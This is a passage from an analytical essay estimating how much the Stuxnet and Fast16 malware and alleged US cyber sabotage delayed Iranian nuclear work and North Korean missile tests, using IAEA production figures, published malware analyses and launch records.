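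The administration was also judging its own operation, which is a reason to want to see its method, though not proof that it exaggerated. A later article from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says covert action "repeatedly, if briefly" set the programme back. Several brief setbacks could add up to two years, but nobody has published that calculation.

### What the production figures show

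Jones measured uranium output instead of counting centrifuges. He took the IAEA's cumulative totals for low-enriched uranium, subtracted each from the next, converted the mass of uranium hexafluoride to the mass of uranium it contained, and divided by the length of the interval to get an average production rate.

| Interval | Average production of LEU (kg of uranium a month) |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2008 to 31 January 2009 | 52 |
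| 1 February to 31 May 2009 | 53 |
| 1 June to 31 July 2009 | 57 |
| 1 August to 31 October 2009 | 57 |
| 22 November 2009 to 29 January 2010 | 78 |
| 30 January to 1 May 2010 | 81 |
| 2 May to 6 August 2010 | 80 |
| 7 August to 31 October 2010 | 91 |

Output rose by about 40% in the winter of 2009–10, although fewer cascades were running, and then stayed level until the autumn. Jones calculated that each centrifuge's output had risen by about 75%, from 0.5 to 0.87 SWU a year. He concluded that the four-month loss he had allowed for had not happened, and that there was no sign of an attack in the production data.

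The data are good but not perfect. Inspectors based their production figures between physical inventories on Iranian logbooks and calculations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Increased Safeguards at Natanz*. Jones also left out the three weeks before the inventory of 22 November 2009, which fall close to the suspected damage. The cumulative totals on either side of that gap imply a rate of only about 40 kg a month. This could be a real dip or a correction made when inspectors measured the stock. Either way, the difference is less than 15 kg, so it hardly affects his result.

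ISIS looked at the same figures and reached a conclusion that sounds close to Jones's. In February 2011, as Dawn quotes it, the institute wrote that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup of LEU". This view usefully treats expansion and LEU buildup as separate milestones. It also fits the inspectors' counts, since output grew while thousands of installed machines were not enriching.

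But the two halves of the conclusion are hard to separate, because an enrichment plant expands in order to make more LEU. The build-up of LEU did not fall behind its earlier pace, but if Stuxnet slowed an expansion that would have put more cascades to work, the build-up was slower than it would have been without the attack. Albright and colleagues had come close to saying so two months earlier, when they noted that output was far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve and that Iran might have missed its expected production.

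Lindsay, as quoted by Cato, says Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". His article, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), treats the attack as a disruption of enrichment in 2010. The IAEA found 31 cascades enriching on 20 February 2011, one more than at the peak of May 2009, and this recovery is the strongest support for calling the effect temporary. Jones would reply that there was no slowdown, because monthly output never fell below its 2009 level. Both can be right, because the plant may have enriched faster than before but more slowly than it would have without the attack.

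### Three counterfactuals

The size of the slowdown depends on what one assumes Iran would have done without Stuxnet. Jones's figures allow a calculation for 22 November 2009 to 31 October 2010, a little over 11 months. The IAEA (2010) gives the inventory at the start, and ISIS reported the total at the end. Iran produced 1,375 kg of uranium hexafluoride in between, containing about 930 kg of uranium.

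The claim of no delay assumes that, without Stuxnet, output would have stayed at the late-2009 rate of 57 kg a month. Iran would then have made about 640 kg. It made 290 kg more than that, so on this assumption it lost no output.

For most of 2010, 23 or 24 cascades made about 80 kg a month, or 3.4 kg each. If Iran had kept 30 cascades running at that rate, they would have made 102 kg a month, for a total of 1,150 kg. On that assumption, Iran lost about 220 kg, or between two and three months' production at the rates of 2010. Starting the comparison in June 2009 would add about 30 or 40 kg.

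The third possibility is that Iran would also have started machines that it had installed but was not using. Evidence from before the damage suggests it meant to start at least some of them. On 31 May 2009 the IAEA (2009) counted 2,132 centrifuges under vacuum in addition to the 4,920 that were enriching. Albright and Shire (2009), in *IAEA Report on Iran*, described all 7,052 as either enriching or ready to begin. These made up 43 cascades, which at 3.4 kg each would have produced 146 kg a month, raising the loss to about 720 kg. That June, a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, expected only nine more cascades to start soon. That would have brought the number in operation to 39 and the loss to about 560 kg.

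One can set an upper limit on the loss by assuming that Iran would have run every centrifuge it had installed. The IAEA's counts between November 2009 and November 2010 range from 8,426 to 8,856 machines, or about 53 cascades on average. These would have made about 180 kg a month. On this assumption, the loss is 1,100 kg.

A loss in kilograms still has to be converted into a delay. Jones supplies a suitable milestone, the 1,900 kg of LEU that could be enriched further to make one bomb. Iran's cumulative production passed that amount in early August 2010, so only the date it would have done so without Stuxnet has to be estimated. Iran had made 1,222 kg by 22 November 2009 and needed another 678 kg to reach the milestone.

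| Assumed course without the attack | Output (kg a month) | Loss by 31 October 2010 | 1,900 kg reached | Delay to 1,900 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays at the late-2009 rate | 57 | None; 290 kg gained | Mid-November 2010 | None; about 3 months early |
| 30 cascades at 2010 productivity | 102 | 220 kg | Mid-June 2010 | 2 months |
| 43 cascades at 2010 productivity | 146 | 720 kg | Mid-April 2010 | 4 months |
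| All installed machines, about 53 cascades | 180 | 1,100 kg | Mid-March 2010 | 5 months |

The delays in the last two rows would be longer for a later milestone, because the gap between the larger hypothetical plant's total output and Iran's actual total grows each month. Suppose the milestone is the total the hypothetical plant would have reached by the end of October. If actual output then stays at 91 kg a month, Iran would need about eight more months to reach the total for 43 cascades and a year to reach the total for 53.

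The same method can test the official figure. To have lost between 18 months and two years of production by October 2010, at 91 kg a month, Iran would have needed the capacity to run between 67 and 81 cascades at 2010 productivity, but it had installed no more than 54. If the administration's estimate was sound, it must have covered something beyond the output of these machines in these months, such as later expansion or the better centrifuges that Sanger mentions.

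The third counterfactual depends on why the machines were idle. In a supplement, the Institute for Science and International Security still counted 41 cascades after the damage that were enriching or ready to accept uranium, but only 23 were enriching. Most of the unused ones were in module A28, where inspectors had seen no sign of mass breakage, and Iran left that module idle until at least the end of August. Perhaps the operators did not dare start new cascades until they understood what was destroying the old ones, in which case Stuxnet caused the lost output. But Iran may have lacked trained staff, or may have preferred to install machines quickly and use them slowly. According to the Arms Control Wonk post, Iran had little experience and probably few trained people earlier on, and had since begun to assemble cascades in large batches. Nobody outside Iran knows how to divide the idle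 months between these causes.

### Whether removing weak machines raised output

The second counterfactual assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the missing cascades would have performed as well as those that kept running. If Iran had shut down its worst machines, the average performance of the rest would have risen without any machine improving, and the missing ones would have added little. If the missing machines had been producing nothing, removing them did not reduce output, and the 220 kg estimate falls to zero.

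The figures for 2009 partly support this. Early that year 24 cascades were enriching and the plant made 52 kg a month. By the end of May Iran had six more in operation, yet output in June and July was only 57 kg a month. If the new cascades had worked as well as the first 24, monthly output would have risen by 13 kg instead of 5 kg.

However, removing weak cascades cannot explain the whole rise in productivity. Even if six or seven of the 30 had contributed nothing, removing them would have raised the average output per cascade by only about 28%, whereas Jones found a rise of about 75%. Output also rose from 52 kg a month in early 2009 to 80 kg a month in 2010, although about 24 cascades were running in both periods.

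Some of the remaining improvement may have come from more machines working inside the cascades that stayed in operation. The IAEA's counts would not have shown this because they assumed full cascades. This would explain the rest of the rise only if an average cascade had about 120 of its 164 machines working in 2009 and all of them in 2010. That is a high rate of breakage, though less surprising if sabotage had been going on for some time. In that case, Stuxnet would have caused part of the low output in 2009, and the first counterfactual would not show how the plant would have performed without an attack.

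Iran does not seem to have fed its centrifuges more gas and extracted less of the U-235 from each kilogram, which is one way to get more LEU from the same machines. In the year to October 2009 it used 10,395 kg of hexafluoride to make 924 kg of LEU, according to Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran*, or about 11.3 kg for each kilogram of product. The IAEA's figures for the period between the November 2009 and October 2010 inventories give a ratio of 10.2, so Iran was extracting more from its feed than in the year before. Albright and colleagues noticed that efficiency slipped somewhat after February 2010, but they could not say whether Stuxnet was the reason.

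Later output figures suggest that the additional cascades may have performed about as well as the others, which modestly favours the second counterfactual. In November 2010, when Iran had 1,044 more machines running, Albright and colleagues found that LEU output per centrifuge had fallen by about 10%. The newly started machines might have been poor, but the calculation divided three months' output by the number of machines at the end, and Albright and colleagues warned that nobody knew the average number in operation. If the additional cascades started at an even pace through the period and performed like the others, monthly output would have risen from 80 kg to about 90 kg, close to the actual figure of 91 kg. This evidence is limited because the starting dates are a guess and the IAEA noted that some of the 4,816 machines were possibly receiving no uranium.

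The 220 kg is best treated as an upper limit for a plant of 30 cascades. If the missing machines were half as productive as the rest, Iran lost about 110 kg, or a little over a month's output. This uncertainty matters less for the larger plants, where most of the hypothetical output comes from machines in A28 whose performance had never been tested.

### Whether the attack helped Iran

Barzashka (2013) goes further than Jones, arguing that the evidence of damage is circumstantial and that the 2009 version of Stuxnet may, in hindsight, have benefited Iran. Her paper, *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, appeared in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute. It relies mainly on the IAEA's physical inventory data, which show the plant's performance improving year on year.

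She suggests several ways an attack could help its victim. Iran became more cautious about protecting its nuclear sites, which would make the next cyberattack harder. The belief that the programme had suffered a major setback let it "progress quietly", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. Another argument, reported in a press summary in Datamation, is that the malware exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed. These suggestions are reasonable, and the last is at least consistent with the jump in output during the months when Iran was replacing centrifuges. Engineers searching for the cause of the breakages might well have learned to run the plant better.

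But Iran's LEU production might have grown as fast or faster without the attack, as Barzashka partly concedes. By Jones's figures, the plant made about 1.9 kg a month in 2009 for each of its 30 cascades at the peak, and about 3.4 kg in 2010 for each one running. At 2.7 kg each, 30 cascades would have matched the actual output of 80 kg a month. So Stuxnet increased production only if it caused at least half of the rise in output per cascade, and nobody has shown that it caused any. If Iran would otherwise have run 43 cascades, Stuxnet would have had to cause practically all of the rise.

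Barzashka's two lines of argument are also in tension. If it is doubtful that the malware reached Natanz or did much there, it is equally doubtful that Iran learned much from fighting it. The claim about quiet progress is also weak, because governments could follow Iran's progress through the counts the IAEA kept publishing, and within months of the discovery Jones and ISIS were saying openly that Iran's LEU was still growing. Better security is the most convincing benefit, since it would follow from the discovery of Stuxnet even if few centrifuges had broken, but it concerns future attacks and cannot be measured in kilograms of LEU.

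Timing is a separate and stronger part of her case. The Daily Dot quotes her as saying that Iran was not about to make a weapon in 2009 and 2010, and that a cyberattack launched once it had begun producing weapons-grade material could have bought valuable time. A two-month delay matters a great deal to governments during such a crisis, but perhaps very little when the victim has not decided to build a bomb. On this view, the attackers could have saved their surprise attack for later. They could reply that waiting risked making the malware useless, because Iran might have changed its control systems or found the malware on its own.

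### How Stuxnet acquired its importance

People still cite the long estimates despite the production figures, and a study of the literature on Stuxnet partly explains why. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Aanonsen (2025) asks how people came to regard the attack as strategically important, not whether it worked. Aanonsen argues that officials, scholars, journalists and security companies produce strategic importance from their assumptions, the technical means they have and what governments want to do, and that it does not exist in the attack itself.

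The thesis traces this process from its beginnings under President Bush. He reportedly wanted a third option besides supporting an Israeli air strike and relying on negotiation, and a cyber operation gave him one. Security scholars then treated Stuxnet as evidence that such operations can replace military force or ease tension in a crisis. Technical reports such as Symantec's made the threat seem an established fact. Officials in Washington warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and budgets for cyber defence grew. Research on deterring cyberattacks also flourished in these years, but declined abruptly after 2016, when Russian interference in the US election shifted attention to information campaigns.

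Some writers also credit Stuxnet with helping to bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement by pushing Iran to negotiate. Cato disputes this, pointing out that Iran offered in 2003 to open its programme to intrusive inspections, and that in 2010, when Stuxnet was still unknown to the public, it agreed to send low-enriched uranium abroad. Cato sees no sign that damaged centrifuges influenced the 2010 decision. Like the dispute about delay, this one depends on what Iran would have done without the attack.

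Aanonsen's account helps explain how a figure of two years could circulate without a published method. It suited people who wanted an alternative to bombing, and people who feared the next attack had no reason to dispute it. But the thesis relies on a reading of the literature and on other researchers' counts of newspaper mentions and publications, and it does not trace how any estimate of the delay affected a decision. The 2-year figure could also have been useful without being false. Aanonsen quotes Lindsay's later judgement that Stuxnet affected ideas about cyber warfare more than it affected Iranian enrichment. Even so, the thesis lists "delays in technological development" among the attack's results and refers to "the setback caused by Stuxnet". It also dates the steady growth of Iran's programme from 2013, but an interim agreement that year stopped several years of growth.

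## Fast16: false results in nuclear weapons simulations

Fast16 is malware from 2005 that falsified the results of computer simulations of explosions, apparently those of a nuclear weapons programme. Analysts could at least test the claims about Stuxnet against the inspectors' figures, but they have no comparable figures for Fast16. It was an integrity attack on research, which produces knowledge rather than kilograms of uranium, and outsiders disagree about whether the programme it seems to have targeted was still running.

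The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed software that the agency's operators might find on a target's computer. It included fast16, with a note that there was nothing to see. Someone uploaded a sample to a virus-scanning site that October. According to the journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found the sample in 2019. He tried for years to decipher it and succeeded only when he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, used AI to help. They published their findings in April 2026.

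### From corrupted arithmetic to a weapons simulation

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) gives a compile date of 19 July 2005 for the part of the malware that altered calculations and 30 August for the program that carried it. Guerrero-Saade and Kamluk found that the code corrupted high-precision arithmetic, but they could not tell what the arithmetic was for. They searched a large collection of old software for the instruction patterns that the malware looks for, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. The closest matches were three engineering packages, including LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. They suggested that small, systematic errors could slow research, degrade equipment over time or even contribute to a catastrophe.

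Within days, a security researcher's blog post, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), had described how the malware distorts a simulation's values. Below a first threshold, it leaves them unchanged. Above a second, it applies a fixed reduction, and between the two the reduction grows linearly. The researcher guessed that the target was a simulation of how materials bear stress, and that the aim was to make engineers trust a part that would later break. If that guess were right, Fast16 would have been a way of wrecking hardware, and any delay would have come from the damage.

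Symantec's *Fast16* (2026), published in May, confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified a second, a similar program called AUTODYN. The tampering starts only when the simulation includes a high explosive and the density of the simulated material passes 30 grams per cubic centimetre (g/cm³). Solid uranium has a density of about 19 g/cm³, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core until it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) notes that the threshold would also fit plutonium. But the code contains the reference value 19, which David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, recognised as the density of uranium at ordinary pressure.

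The software would have worked normally for ordinary tasks, so a group that suspected a fault and simulated a crash with a known answer would have got the right answer. SentinelLABS notes that a check on a separate computer would normally expose this kind of sabotage, but the infected computers on a network would all have produced the same wrong result.

### How large the errors were

Symantec's analysis gives enough detail to calculate the size of the distortion. In the LS-DYNA version, the malware lowers the computed stresses in the material, which here amount to its pressure. If ρ is the density, ρₑ the density at which the reduction stops growing, and fₑ the fraction of the true value that remains there, the fraction left at any density from 30 to ρₑ is

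f(ρ) = 1 − (1 − fₑ) × (ρ − 30) / (ρₑ − 30)

Symantec lists one such setting for LS-DYNA and four for different builds of AUTODYN. The last two columns below apply the formula at 31 and 33 g/cm³, about the densities Albright thinks an Iranian design of the time would have reached. His estimate appears in a passage from his analysis in Reversemode's later post, *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?*

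| Program | Reduction stops growing at (g/cm³) | Share of true value left there | Reduction at 31 g/cm³ | Reduction at 33 g/cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | 60 | 1% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| AUTODYN | 60 | 42% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| AUTODYN | 48 | 8% | 5.1% | 15.3% |
| AUTODYN | 47 | 10% | 5.3% | 15.9% |
| AUTODYN | 40 | 10% | 9.0% | 27.0% |

Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual in their graphs if the malware lowered the correct values by 1 to 5%. At 31 g/cm³, two of the five settings stay within that range and two more are just above it, but at 33 g/cm³ none stays within it. His suggestion therefore fits a simulation that barely passed the threshold, but fits poorly at the upper end of the densities he considers likely.

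The errors in the finished graph could also have been larger than the table suggests. Programs like LS-DYNA calculate an explosion in many tiny steps, each starting from the result of the last. If the pressure is too low at one step, the core resists less and is denser at the next, where the pressure reduction is larger still. In a test by Symantec, the malware made the simulated core compress beyond the 33 g/cm³ it should have reached.

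Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed that something was wrong, because the malware changes single values and leaves others that should agree with them. Reversemode says the altered run also violates conservation of energy and momentum, though the gradual slope may have kept the simulation from failing outright. But the engineers had little to compare their results with, because public measurements of uranium become scarce above 30 g/cm³ and much of the rest is classified. Albright argues that at such compressions a designer depends on the model more than on experimental data. A team that saw a strange curve could reasonably have blamed its own model of uranium.

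The engineers could also have noticed bad results without suspecting sabotage. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that in 2005 people still mostly trusted computers. This case may delay a programme the most, because a team that blames its own physics may spend months looking for a nonexistent mistake. A team that notices nothing loses no time looking for a fault, and one that discovers the malware can remove it and repeat the affected runs.

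### Whether the design looked worse or better

The published accounts disagree about what the engineers would have seen. According to Zero Day, the false data showed too little pressure for the core to become supercritical, the state in which a chain reaction grows explosively. The engineers would have concluded that a working design had failed. They might then have changed their equations or added explosive, but the next run would also have appeared to fail. Albright expects that this would have wasted time and resources and lowered morale, and Zero Day adds that it might have caused conflict within the team.

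Reversemode reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same code. It argues that artificially low pressure makes the simulated core too soft, so the core compresses too far and a mediocre design looks excellent. Symantec's test supports this, at least for the density. Zero Day could still be right about engineers who judged a run by its pressure graph, since the pressure would have been too low for the density shown. It is also unclear which quantity each build of the malware changes. Symantec leaves open the direction in which the results misled engineers and says Fast16 would probably have caused delay whether the simulations showed false success, false failure or plain anomalies.

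The length of the delay depends heavily on whether the malware made simulations falsely show failure or falsely show success. A false failure delays the programme immediately, because people redesign something that already worked. A false success causes no delay until the team builds and tests the device, and until then the project may even seem ahead of schedule. Albright doubts that the faulty numbers ever reached real hardware. If he is right, and Reversemode is right that the simulations falsely showed success, the malware may have given the programme mistaken confidence but delayed it very little.

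### Ten versions of the software

The best evidence that anyone reacted to the false results is the order in which the malware's makers seem to have added support for different versions of the software. The malware's 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Symantec noticed that a group for an older build comes after one for a newer build. If the makers added the groups in order, as they needed them, the engineers may have met an anomaly, blamed the latest version and gone back to an earlier one, and the makers then had to add support for it. Zero Day reports the same idea and adds that the makers may have been receiving fresh intelligence whenever the engineers changed versions.

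Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal and says it "remains unclear" how the users reacted. The order has other possible explanations. The makers might have learned late that a second team was using an old build, or obtained a copy of it only then. Engineers also change versions for ordinary reasons, such as a licence or an old input file that the new release can't read. Most of the ten builds probably reflect routine updates, so only the step back to an older build suggests trouble.

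The rules are in the part of the malware with a compile date of July 2005, so any return to an older build that they reflect must have happened before then. In that case an earlier version of Fast16 would already have been altering results, but researchers have found only one version. The rules are therefore not evidence of what the 2005 version achieved after its release. The Slovenian news report *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026) said in April that there was no evidence anyone had used Fast16 for sabotage. Zero Day interprets the mention in the NSA files as a sign that someone did use it, though nobody knows when. Fast16's support for ten builds also suggests that it was used, because adding that support would have been a great deal of work for a tool that stayed in the laboratory.

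None of these analyses gives the delay in months or years. SentinelLABS says such errors could slow research, and Zero Day writes of possible "significant delays". In June, *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) still listed the malware's author, its target and any effect on history among the unknowns. Help Net Security's August account describes the distorted results but doesn't quantify the delay either.

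### Whether there was a programme to delay

The evidence that Iran was the target is circumstantial. Albright says academic publications show that people in Iran used both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN in those years, and the timing and the focus on uranium also fit. Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain it was Iran, but Albright, the one expert it quotes, says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, carried in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran a "credible target". It is more definite that the victim was a group within a weapons programme that calculated how an implosion compresses a uranium core.

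The counterfactual depends on which country is assumed to be the target. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in October 2006, little more than a year after the compile date, so any delay to that test would have had to fit within that period. Iran has never tested one, so there is no actual test date to compare with a counterfactual one.

Even if Iran was the target, the Amad Project, its large secret weapons effort, may no longer have been running. US intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Israeli and German intelligence agreed about the halt but believed Iran had resumed the work in 2005. According to Zero Day, Albright believes research continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations instead of physical tests. Such a programme would have been unusually vulnerable to Fast16 because it had no physical tests to check the simulations against.

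An invented example shows how much depends on who is right. Suppose Fast16 wasted half of a design group's work for two years, and let p be the group's pace as a share of its pace before 2003. The lost work, in months of work at the old pace, is

L = 0.5 × 24 × p = 12p

| Pace after 2003 | Work lost (months at the old pace) | Delay to a finished design if the pace stays the same | Delay if Iran later returns to the old pace |
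|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 | 12 months | 12 months |
| One tenth | 1.2 | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Halted | 0 | No date to delay | None |

The middle row is closest to Albright's view, though he gives no proportion. In that row, the same sabotage delays the work by a year if the group stays small, or by about five weeks if the government later decides to build a bomb and restores the old staff and budget. The malware's makers could not have known which would happen. In the last row, Fast16 had no work to spoil. Its makers may still have believed there was work to spoil, since Zero Day says intelligence agencies thought in 2003–2005 that the programme was active. The malware's existence therefore doesn't show that the Americans were wrong in 2007.

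If Symantec's reading is correct, the order of the software builds would be better evidence on this point, because it would mean that an engineer simulating an implosion went back to an older build before July 2005. If that happened in Iran after the 2003 halt, research continued in some form. If it happened before the halt, Fast16 hit the programme while it was at full size, and the first row would apply to that period. The release dates of the ten builds might help distinguish the two cases, but Symantec does not list those dates.

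The programme also had difficulties that malware did not cause. Iranian documents describe design problems and gaps in scientific knowledge before 2003, and Albright thinks these lasted into the period when Fast16 was active. An analyst who saw only a stalled design group in 2006 could easily attribute the whole delay to the malware.

A delay to the design would not necessarily have delayed a bomb, which also needs uranium. Natanz had produced no low-enriched uranium before February 2007, and it passed the 1,900 kg that Jones took as enough for one bomb only in August 2010. Further enrichment would have taken until about October of that year, and Jones allowed less than a year for making the mechanical parts. On those figures, a design ready by the autumn of 2009 would not have held up the bomb. If the group would otherwise have finished in 2007, Fast16 could have delayed the design by two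 years without changing the date of the first weapon. But a small group working at a tenth of its old pace might not have finished until long after 2009, in which case every month lost to the malware could have delayed the bomb by a month. The possible delay to a bomb is therefore largest if the programme was slow but still active, and it might have been zero if Iran had kept the project at full strength.

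The driver's age puts a rough limit on how long the sabotage lasted. SentinelLABS notes that a driver this old will not run on Windows 7, released in October 2009, or on later versions. The false results would have stopped when the group moved to computers running Windows 7 or later, unless the makers had an updated version that nobody has found.

### Records that would settle the question

Simulation logs would be the most useful evidence. They would record which build the engineers used on which day, how often they repeated a failed run and what they changed in between. If the input files also survive, investigators could rerun a single calculation on a clean copy of the same build and see the result the engineers should have got, which is impossible with a centrifuge hall. But the old software is hard to find. Guerrero-Saade told Fountain that you can't just buy it, and Reversemode's author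 was still appealing for a copy of AUTODYN from about 2005.

To estimate what the engineers would have done with clean results, one also needs project schedules that give the planned date for a finished design and the tasks waiting for it, and staff lists or budgets that show the pace of work after 2003. Minutes of meetings might show whether anybody blamed the software. Modelling in Iran may have continued for much longer than the malware could have worked. A report from the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) covers Iranian computer modelling related to nuclear weapons after 2016, when the nuclear agreement that prohibited it took effect.

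Some of these records may exist in the archive of nuclear documents that Israel took from Iran in 2018. When Israel's prime minister presented the archive that year, he showed a video of an implosion simulated with LS-DYNA. Reversemode measured the core in the video and found that its density rose about 2.5-fold, to roughly 47 g/cm³. Albright thinks Iran would have had difficulty even doubling the density in 2005. Reversemode therefore asks whether the video shows a run that Fast16 had altered.

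The blog's best argument is that the pressure in the video seems to fall while the core is still being compressed, as it would with the malware running, although this assumes that the colours show pressure. Reversemode also notes that 47 appears among the densities in Fast16's settings. That match is weak because Symantec lists 47 under AUTODYN, whereas the LS-DYNA setting has 60, and because the number marks where the reduction stops growing, not where the core stops shrinking. The density estimate is also sensitive to small measurement errors, because density depends on the cube of the radius. An error of 3% in the ratio of the two radii would put the final density between about 43 and 51.

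An inexperienced team could also have produced an impossible result by choosing a poor model of uranium. The blog's author says he is not qualified to decide. If specialists traced the video to Fast16, this would show that the malware reached an Iranian weapons simulation and, in this case, made the design look too good. They would still need the team's later records to learn whether anyone believed the result and how long the team took to discover it was wrong.

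## North Korea's missile failures and the claim of sabotage

In 2016 North Korea began test flights of a new missile, the Musudan, and by the usual count seven of its eight launches failed. The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (March 2017) offered a possible explanation. It reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on the missile programme, hoping to spoil test launches in their opening seconds. Advocates of such efforts believed they had delayed by several years North Korea's ability to threaten American cities with nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The newspaper withheld the details after talks with intelligence officials, so outsiders had no code or list of supposedly sabotaged launches to examine.

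Officials who spoke on the record confirmed much less. K.T. McFarland, the deputy national security adviser, declined to discuss covert operations when asked about a failed launch in April 2017 (The Washington Times, 2017). *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, a *Times* article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, defended the use of cyber tools against weapons programmes but did not confirm that the United States had used them on North Korea. It adds that even inside the US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which ran the operation, it was nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused any particular failure. Former senior Obama officials still called the sabotage's contribution unclear in early 2018, according to *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, another *Times*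 article, reprinted by WRAL. There is good evidence that the effort existed, but the people behind it apparently did not know how well it had worked.

### The Musudan's test record

The Musudan is an intermediate-range missile thought to be able to reach the American base on Guam. The launch data below come from *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)*, a public record kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

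| Date in 2016 | Launches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 1 | Failed |
| 27 April | 1 | Failed |
| 28 April | 1 | Failed |
| 30 May | 1 | Failed |
| 21 June | 2 | One broke up after 150 km; one flew 400 km and succeeded |
| 9 October | 1 | Failed; perhaps not a Musudan |
| 19 October | 1 | Failed; perhaps not a Musudan |

Several entries are uncertain. 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, could not confirm in *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016) whether one or two missiles had failed in late April, or whether they were Musudans. The first October date is probably wrong, because the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *N. Korea’s failed missile tests could have involved KN-08* puts the two launches on 15 and 20 October.

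The American and South Korean militaries identified both October missiles as Musudans. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, was not convinced, because satellite images showed much larger burn marks than earlier Musudan launches had left. One of his colleagues keeps the data behind NTI's *The CNS North Korea Missile Test Database*, which covers missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* (Lewis, 2017) counts five Musudan failures in six launches and assigns two more failures to an unidentified ICBM.

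North Korea halted Musudan tests in October 2016 and turned to missiles with a different engine. The first of these, the Hwasong-12, also failed in its early tests. One exploded within seconds in mid-April 2017, according to NBC News' *That North Korean Missile Really Worked, Say U.S. Officials* (2017), and *When a North Korean Missile Accidentally Hit a North Korean City* (2018) describes another failure on 28 April. A third missile, which flew only 60 km on 5 April, may also have been a Hwasong-12, judging by a later correction to CSIS's *North Korea Tests Medium Range Ballistic Missile*. The Hwasong-12 then flew successfully on 14 May. Two ICBMs also succeeded that year, the Hwasong-14 on 4 and 28 July and the larger Hwasong-15 in November.

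### Sabotage, design, haste and faulty parts

The Star-Advertiser article gives two arguments for sabotage. The first is that North Korea's missiles failed much more often than those of most other programmes. The second is that they were reliable into the 2000s and then began to fail, whereas rockets usually become more reliable as engineers gain experience.

The second argument compares different missiles. Lewis reports that 51 of the 66 missiles launched between the start of 2014 and April 2017 succeeded. The failures were concentrated in new types, while the older Scuds and Nodongs kept working. Lewis treats this as evidence against sabotage, but sabotage would also explain the pattern, because an attacker would probably have aimed at the new long-range missiles. The Musudan's failures can't be compared with an earlier record, because CSIS records no North Korean launch of one before April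 2016, two years after Obama's order.

John Schilling, an aerospace engineer, doubts the cyberattack theory because most of the missiles failed early. In 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017), he argues that missiles of this kind contain few programmable electronics and have almost no connection to the outside world. He adds that an attacker would want a missile to fail far from the pad, where North Korean engineers could not film it or collect the wreckage. But the *Times* had described an effort aimed at the opening seconds of flight. Schilling was relying on press reports, as the moderator of a briefing by 38 North (2017) made clear, so his argument is evidence of what a sensible attacker would do, not of what the Pentagon tried.

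The Musudan's design is a good reason to expect failures even without an attack. North Korea had adapted and lengthened the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile from the 1960s. Elleman and Werk (2016), in *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?*, call the Musudan's high-pressure engine far more advanced than anything North Korean engineers had used. The Soviet missile also sat in a temperature-controlled launch tube, while the Musudan had to survive transport by road. In *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success*, Michael Elleman, a missile specialist, suspects that the engine or its unusual position inside the fuel tank caused the failures, because many of the missiles failed soon after ignition. A simulation in 38 North's *North Korea's Musudan Missile* (2016) showed that the changes to the Soviet design worsened performance by every meaningful measure, although a missile can perform poorly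 and still be reliable.

Schilling thinks the engineers found and fixed one fault. He writes in 38 North's *Musudan Could Be Operational Sooner Than Expected* (2016) that the first four missiles tumbled out of control, and that the engineers then added grid fins, lattice-shaped stabilisers. Both June missiles flew some distance. If he is right, instability probably caused some of the earlier failures. However, CSIS lists the first four as failures to launch, which conflicts with his claim that they tumbled. When a reader questioned him, Schilling also acknowledged that he was only inferring that those four had no fins.

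Haste would have let any design fault cause more failures. Proper investigations of failed launches can take months, according to the Lowy Institute's *North Korea's missile tests keep failing*, yet by CSIS's dates the second and third launches were one day apart. The June launches were only two hours apart. 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016) concluded that this gap left the engineers little chance of understanding what had gone wrong. Schilling said at the 38 North briefing that early American and Soviet programmes that tested every month also had many failures, whereas programmes that test once or twice a year usually reduce their failure rate fairly early.

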